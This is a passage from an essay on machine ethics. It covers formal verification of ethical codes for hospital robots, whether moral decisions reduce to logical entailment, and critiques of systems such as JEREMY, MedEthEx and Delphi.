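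| Consequence engine | It lets a human fall only if it predicts a fall whatever it does | a program | The predictions are correct |
| Plan-choosing agent | It picks the least bad plan on offer | a program | The planner suggests good plans and lists their violations correctly |
| Corrected drone | It avoids the playground with the required probability | a model of the wind and the town | The real wind has the same probabilities |
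| Penalty planner | It finds the best plan for its mode | a program | The map, the rules and the penalties are right |

The results for the hospital codes also depended on the premise that the robots comply. The proofs about programs remove part of that premise by showing that a particular piece of software makes its choice in the required way. The rest mostly concerns whether the robot has the right information about its surroundings. This problem does not arise in Pac-Man and the coin grids, because the simulated world has no features beyond those in its program. Games are therefore convenient for testing a method, but success in them provides little evidence about how it would work in a building full of people.

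Only the consequence engine has a proof about a model, a proof about a program and trials with physical robots. But AJPF verified the Java version on the grid, while the robots ran the original software, and no proof covers the code that steered A towards H.

The arena trials included what the proofs left out, such as noise, delays and imperfect steering. They revealed the robot's failure to choose between H and H2, which the grid had hidden. But a small number of trials can rule out only fairly high failure rates. If a robot succeeded in 33 runs out of 33, its true failure rate could still be as high as 9 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To rule out a failure rate above one in a thousand, a hospital would need about 3,000 runs without a failure, and the result would apply only to conditions like those in the trials.

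Combining proof and experiment would make better use of both. Since the engine provably never lets a person fall when it predicts a way to prevent it, the hospital wouldn't need to test how the engine ranks actions. Its trials could focus on how often the predictions are wrong, especially when people behave unexpectedly, and on whether the robot carries out the action the engine selects. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield proposed connecting their verified engine to physical robots to study how proof and experiment can complement each other.

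## Whether ethical decisions reduce to logical entailment

Suppose every premise about the ward is true, the code is consistent, and R1 and R2 always comply. The prover can then derive each robot's duties, and the robots carry them out. If ethical decisions reduce to logical entailment, nothing ethical is left to decide that night, because deciding what to do just means deriving what follows from the code and the premises.

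### What speaks for reduction

Bringsjord and colleagues place their work in the spirit of Leibniz, who hoped that philosophers would one day settle disputes by saying "Let us calculate". They argue that a claim about what someone ought to do is by definition a declarative sentence, and that anyone defending it must rely on logic.

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, add that moral thinking is systematic. Someone who can think that it is wrong for Jane to lie to Mary for no reason can also think that it is wrong for Mary to lie to Jane. This suggests a general rule in which any two people can fill the roles. Language models trained on text now handle such swaps, so the example doesn't prove that a machine must contain written rules. But a verdict on one case commits people to the same verdict on cases that don't differ in any relevant way, and logic describes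 that commitment well.

A readable proof also helps people who disagree with a verdict. If H1's family object to something R1 did, they can go through the premises and find the one they reject.

However, the prover can't supply the first ethical premise. Kim and colleagues adopt the philosopher Daniel Singer's principle that no valid argument leads from purely non-normative premises to a relevantly normative conclusion. On the ward, the normative premises come from the code, and J is as good a source of them as O*. To show that logic favours O*, a defender of reduction has to find ethical content in logic itself.

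### Tests derived from having reasons

Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, try to find that content in the idea of an action. A sneeze has only causes, but an action also has reasons, which the agent takes to justify it. Every action therefore comes with a plan of the form "if these reasons apply, do this". Whether reasons justify an act doesn't depend on who has them, so an agent who acts on them must accept that anyone else may do the same. From this, Hooker and Kim derive three tests:

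- *Generalisation.* The agent must be able to believe rationally that its reasons would still apply if everyone who had them acted on them.
- *Autonomy.* The agent must not adopt a plan that it is rationally bound to think will interfere with other people's ethical plans, unless they have given informed consent.
- *Utility.* Among the acts that pass the other two tests, the agent must choose one that it can rationally believe produces at least as much total expected utility as any other.

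The first test in symbols, with C for the reasons and A for the act, is that agent *a*'s plan passes only if

◇P(C(*a*) and A(*a*) and, for every *x*, C(*x*) ⇒ A(*x*))

Here ◇ means "*a* can rationally believe that", P means "it is physically possible that", and ⇒ means that the agent takes the reasons to justify the act. Suppose a thief steals a watch because he wants one and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, shops would lock up their watches and he couldn't get away with it, so the plan fails. We can use logic to derive the sentence to check, but we need observation to determine whether it is true. Kim and colleagues suggest asking shop owners how they would respond to widespread theft.

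Code J fails the tests even without a ranking of outcomes. Hooker and Kim treat the programmer as the agent, so the plan being tested is "if ending one patient's life support would save five others, have the robot end it". H1 presumably has plans for after her recovery. Her death would interfere with all of them, and she has not consented, so the programmer's plan fails the autonomy test.

H2 gets less protection because Hooker and Kim hold that a preference isn't a plan of action. In one of their examples, a patient refuses medicine and doesn't want a supervisor to know. They conclude that telling the supervisor doesn't by itself violate the patient's autonomy, because it doesn't interfere with anything the patient plans to do. Similarly, H2 wants pain relief but may have no plans for the night that the pain would disrupt. If so, H2's claim to the drug would depend on the utility test, which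 compares the pain with whatever else the hospital could do with the money.

The derivation of the autonomy test also has a gap. Kim and colleagues argue that people who override someone else's plans for certain reasons contradict themselves, because they must accept that others may override their plans for the same reasons. But a sincere supporter of J could avoid this contradiction by making all their own plans conditional on not being needed as an organ donor. J would still fail the test, because H1 has made no such exception, but consistency alone would no longer give the supporter a reason to accept the test. The supporter would also have to accept that H1's plans matter as they stand. Kim and colleagues don't claim to prove that the ethical tradition behind their tests is superior.

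### Whether anyone can write morality down

Reduction also requires principles that someone can state. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a definition of the codifiability thesis as the claim that universal rules could capture the true moral theory and that a morally uneducated person could apply them competently in any situation. Moral particularists reject this thesis. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, they think an act's rightness depends on how its relevant features combine in context, mainly because principles have exceptions and those exceptions often have exceptions too.

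Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, use this view against autonomous weapons. *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) sets out their argument as follows:

1. Autonomous weapons can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore, autonomous weapons cannot exercise moral judgement.

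For the second step, they cite philosophers such as John McDowell, who held that mechanically applying any code, however subtle, will seem wrong in some cases.

*Should we stop killer robots?* replies that the first step overlooks machine learning, in which a machine infers principles from examples. This reply has become much stronger since 2015. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which people rated language models' moral advice as highly as that of professional ethicists, or higher. Nobody gave these models a complete list of moral rules. The paper also cites evidence of gaps between the models' abstract principles and their verdicts on particular cases. However, the reply defends machines in general, and a theorem prover still needs its principles written down.

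A better defence of the prover is that a complete code is always possible for a fixed list of facts, because a table can list a verdict for every combination, even with exceptions to exceptions. A particularist can answer that such a table isn't a principle, or that no fixed list of facts is long enough. The second answer is more serious for a hospital. The table might record that a patient refused treatment but not that a relative had pressured her to refuse, and that missing fact could reverse the verdict. The hospital can partly compensate by giving the robot a narrow range of tasks and a person to call, if the robot can recognise when something unusual matters.

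### Weighing reasons

Entailment doesn't come in degrees. If O* entails that R2 ought to deliver the drug, the proof is still valid after a reason against delivery is added to the premises. But people making a hard choice often compare the strength of the reasons on each side, and an outweighed reason may still matter, for example because acting against it calls for an apology.

Engineers can reply by putting the strength of each reason into the premises, as they do with weighted norms or Horty's defaults, so that comparing the reasons becomes a deduction. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, describe a simple program of this kind, JEREMY, which applies a utilitarian theory. The user rates how much pleasure or displeasure an act would bring each person, from 2 to -2, and how likely that is, which the program counts as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. JEREMY multiplies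 the two numbers for each person and adds up the results.

Suppose we enter R1's choice into JEREMY. If R1 ends the life support, H1 counts for -2 × 0.8 = -1.6 and each of the five transplant patients for +1.6, for a total of 6.4. If R1 keeps it on, the signs reverse and the total is -6.4. JEREMY therefore recommends killing H1. The arithmetic is correct, but Anderson and colleagues reject the theory behind it, partly because it allows killing one person to save five. We can weigh the outcomes by deduction only after someone has chosen the weights and the rule for combining them.

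The autonomy test shows that a yes-or-no condition can leave out the probability and scale of harm. Kim and colleagues imagine a driver who sees a pedestrian dash in front of the car while another car follows closely. Braking passes the test because it is possible, even if improbable, that the other car will stop in time. Not braking fails because the driver can't rationally believe that the pedestrian would escape serious harm. So the driver should brake. The test would give the same answer even if braking were 95 per cent likely to kill five people in the car behind.

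Using fixed weights also assumes that someone's priorities form a consistent order. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) proposes to test this in language models by setting seven moral principles against one another in pairs, in decisions about military targets. If a model puts the first principle above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first, no ranking fits its choices. The paper also accepts that a dilemma can have more than one legitimate answer, in which case even a consistent set of weights gives only one of them.

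### Learning a rule from experts' verdicts

After JEREMY, Anderson and colleagues built MedEthEx, a program that learns how to weigh duties from ethicists' verdicts on particular cases. It advises on one dilemma, in which a competent adult has refused a recommended treatment and the doctor can either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The program considers three duties: to prevent harm, to benefit the patient, and to respect the patient's autonomy. Each act gets a score for each duty, from -2 for seriously violating it to +2 for satisfying it most fully.

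For this dilemma, 18 combinations of scores are possible. Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four of them:

| Patient's refusal | Scores for trying again (harm, benefit, autonomy) | Scores for accepting | Experts' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic that would probably save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs | +2, +2, -1 | -2, -2, +2 | accept |
| A medicine that only eases symptoms, because of false rumours | 0, +1, -1 | 0, -1, +1 | accept |
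| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | +1, +1, -1 | -1, -1, +1 | try again |
| Simple surgery for a growth on his face, because of depression | 0, +2, -1 | 0, -2, +1 | try again |

The program also received each case with the two acts exchanged, as an example of a wrong verdict. It then used inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that cover all the right verdicts and none of the wrong ones. To compare two acts, it subtracts the second act's scores from the first act's. It learned that the first act is preferable if the differences meet all the conditions in at least one row:

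| Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| any | any | at least 3 |
| at least -1 | at least -3 | at least -1 |
| at least 1 | any | at least -2 |
| any | at least 3 | at least -2 |

In words, the doctor should try again if the refusal isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or deprive the patient of a major benefit. MedEthEx advises on a new case by using a theorem prover to check whether one act is preferable under these rules. The verdict is therefore still entailed, but the program learns the ethical premise.

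Anderson and colleagues chose logical rules because simple weights can't express the relations between the duties. The training cases confirm this, since no positive weights *h*, *b* and *a* for harm, benefit and autonomy can satisfy both the chemotherapy and antibiotic verdicts. The chemotherapy verdict requires 2*h* + 2*b* > 2*a*, so *h* + *b* > *a*, but the antibiotic verdict requires 3*a* > 4*h* + 4*b*, so *a* > *h* + *b*.

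But the conflict depends on the scale. If a fully autonomous refusal scored 8 for autonomy instead of 2, weights of 4 for harm, 2 for benefit and 3 for autonomy would reproduce all 18 verdicts. Weighing and deriving can produce the same decisions, and which one looks adequate depends partly on the choice of scores.

The experts also contributed less to the rule than it seems. Suppose a patient's refusal isn't fully autonomous and would cause some harm but no loss of benefit. MedEthEx recommends trying again, but a rule that accepts this refusal would fit the four training verdicts equally well. The program reached its answer because it favours rules with few conditions. Anderson and colleagues note that the learned rule supports the philosopher W. D. Ross's view that causing harm counts for more than failing to benefit someone, but among the 18 cases, that support depends on the program's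 answer to this one.

The rule also fails outside the dilemma. If two acts have identical scores, all the differences are 0, so the second row makes each act preferable to the other. The same happens if one act is better by 2 on harm and the other by 4 on benefit, while autonomy doesn't differ. These combinations can't occur when the choice is between accepting a refusal and trying again, but they could occur in the other dilemmas with the same duties on which Anderson and colleagues planned to test the rule.

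Hooker and Kim object that a system of this kind inherits the experts' intuitions. Irrelevant details can sway people's moral intuitions, and Hooker and Kim cite evidence that professional ethicists are no more reliable than anyone else. The system also can't help where experts disagree. Anderson and colleagues accept this limit and want the system to pass such cases to a person. That is reasonable for an adviser but less so for a robot that has to act at once.

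Another of Hooker and Kim's objections is weaker. They imagine a company that benefits ten thousand people by letting an innocent manager go to prison, and argue that the violation of her autonomy would have to score -10,001 to outweigh the benefits. Their argument assumes that scores add up across people, as they do in JEREMY. MedEthEx instead combines the intensity of an effect and the number of people affected into a single score that can't exceed 2, and under the first row of its rule, a large enough difference in autonomy decides the outcome whatever the other scores are.

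Hooker and Kim say their method relies on human judgement only for matters of fact. But someone has to identify the agent's real reasons, and the verdict can depend on what those reasons are. In one of their examples, an ambulance driver uses the siren to get to a meeting with the boss. If that is the whole reason, the plan passes the generalisation test, because such situations are rare. If the real reason is that it's important to be on time, the plan fails, because the city would crack down if every driver used the siren for that reason. For a robot's rule, there may be no right description of the reason until the programmers choose one.

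Later systems learned from far more verdicts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Delphi, a model trained on a large collection of moral judgements. Critics objected that the data came from a narrow range of people, and that the model was presented as a future source of moral judgement instead of a record of what those people thought. A hospital that trained R1 on its own staff's verdicts would learn what the staff approve of, but would need a separate argument that those verdicts are right.

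### Acting for the right reason

Purves and colleagues also object to autonomous weapons because a machine, even when it does what morality requires, doesn't do it for moral reasons. *Should we stop killer robots?* tests this objection by comparing a human soldier who has sound moral judgement with a machine that has none. The soldier picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, because he is slow and misreads the situation, while the machine does so 5 per cent of the time. Choosing the soldier because he acts for moral reasons therefore means accepting four times as many wrong targets.

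The patients on the ward have even less reason to care why the robot acts as it does. H2 needs the drug on time, whether R2 brings it out of concern or because its planner rewards deliveries. If someone has to act for good reasons, the overseers who chose O* can do so.

*Why machines cannot be moral* draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita to raise the deeper objection that an ethical dilemma is a problem for a particular person, not just for anyone in a similar situation, so machines could achieve at best "a shallow simulacrum of ethics". This contradicts Hooker and Kim's starting point, that the validity of reasons doesn't depend on who has them. If Gaita is right, a doctor who wonders whether she could live with withdrawing treatment is asking an ethical question that no general premise settles. That seems plausible for some of the doctor's decisions, but much less so for whether R1 may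 kill H1 for her organs.

What counts as the same act can also depend on the reason for it. Bringsjord and colleagues define "term" in English as ending H1's life support, without human authorisation, in order to secure organs for five people. The formula contains only the name "term", so engineers have to decide whether the purpose is part of the act. If it is, R1 could switch off the life support to save electricity without violating O*. If it isn't, O* also forbids R1 from switching off the main ventilator for a few seconds during a fire to move H1 to a portable one, unless someone is there to authorise it.

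### Proofs of conclusions nobody wants

In the fire, R1 may follow O* perfectly and leave H1 to die. The proof that it must not touch the ventilator is valid, but the people who wrote O* would be horrified. Arvan argues in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics* that existing ways of programming ethics lead machines to interpret ethical requirements too strictly, too flexibly or too unpredictably. The two readings of "term" illustrate the first two problems. *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* (2014) argues more generally that machine ethics can't guarantee ethical behaviour, because of the nature of ethics, the limits of computation and the complexity of the world.

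A defender of formal codes can answer that overseers can find such conclusions in advance. They can use the prover to check what O* requires in a fire, which they couldn't do with an unwritten code, and add an exception before anyone gets hurt. This is an advantage, but only for situations that somebody thinks of.

The example also shows a limit of entailment that more premises can't remove. When a code entails an unacceptable conclusion, logic shows that the overseers can't keep the whole code and reject the conclusion, but it doesn't determine which to give up. In the fire, they should obviously change the code. But J's supporters might be just as horrified to learn that their code requires killing H1, and then decide that the code is right and their horror is squeamishness. Anderson and colleagues follow the philosopher John Rawls in comparing principles with judgments about cases and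 revising either until they fit. A prover can find the conflicts at every step, but people have to decide which side to revise.

### Where no code can be stated

Bringsjord and colleagues concede that the logical method is useless if people can't formulate a code for a robot. They strongly recommend against deploying robots in life-or-death situations for which ethicists and computer scientists can't express governing principles in clear English or another natural language.

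How much the recommendation rules out depends on what counts as a governing principle. If the principles must settle every case that might come up, and the particularists are right, it rules out every robot with power over life and death, including R1. If stating some relevant principles is enough, it rules out very little, since even the designers of an autonomous weapon can write "do not attack civilians".

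A more useful reading is that the principles have to settle the decisions the robot will foreseeably face. R1 could then look after a patient on life support under a rule never to end life support without authorisation, but it couldn't decide which of two patients gets the last ventilator unless the hospital had a rule for that. A weapon that has to judge how many civilian deaths a military target justifies would probably not meet the requirement either, because "the harm must not be excessive" is clear English but doesn't settle how many deaths are excessive.

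The recommendation doesn't exclude cruel codes, since J is as easy to state as O*. It also doesn't require the robot to reason from the stated principles. A language model could meet the recommendation if its developers had written a suitable code, even if nobody could prove that the model would follow it. Keeping a robot out of a situation leaves the decision to people, who may also be unable to state their principles and may make more mistakes than the robot would.

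### A filter on acts or the whole decision

Much of this dispute depends on how much of the decision entailment is supposed to determine. It can be used as a filter that rules out some acts, with a planner or a person choosing among the rest. For entailment to determine the whole decision, the premises have to single out one act, or a set of acts among which the choice doesn't matter.

O* works well as a filter. It rules out ending H1's life support and delaying H2's drug, but it doesn't determine whether R1 should next turn H1 in her bed, check her blood pressure or call a nurse. The hospital doesn't need a complete moral theory to know that R1 must not kill a patient for her organs, and it doesn't have to weigh that prohibition against the convenience of the ward. Particularism and the problem of weighing are therefore much less serious objections to a filter than to a complete decision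 procedure.

Kim and colleagues use the generalisation and autonomy tests to rule out some acts, and then use the utility test to choose among the rest. Since they present all three tests only as necessary conditions and don't claim that the list is complete, an act that passes every test might still be wrong.

Particularism threatens a filter that requires proof that an act is permitted, as the 2006 rule does, more than one that blocks only provably forbidden acts. To write permissions for the 2006 rule, the overseers have to know when nothing counts against an act, so they again face the particularist's problem of listing every fact that might matter. If they write "R2 may give the drug when it is due", giving it is provably permitted even on a night when someone else has just given H2 the same drug.
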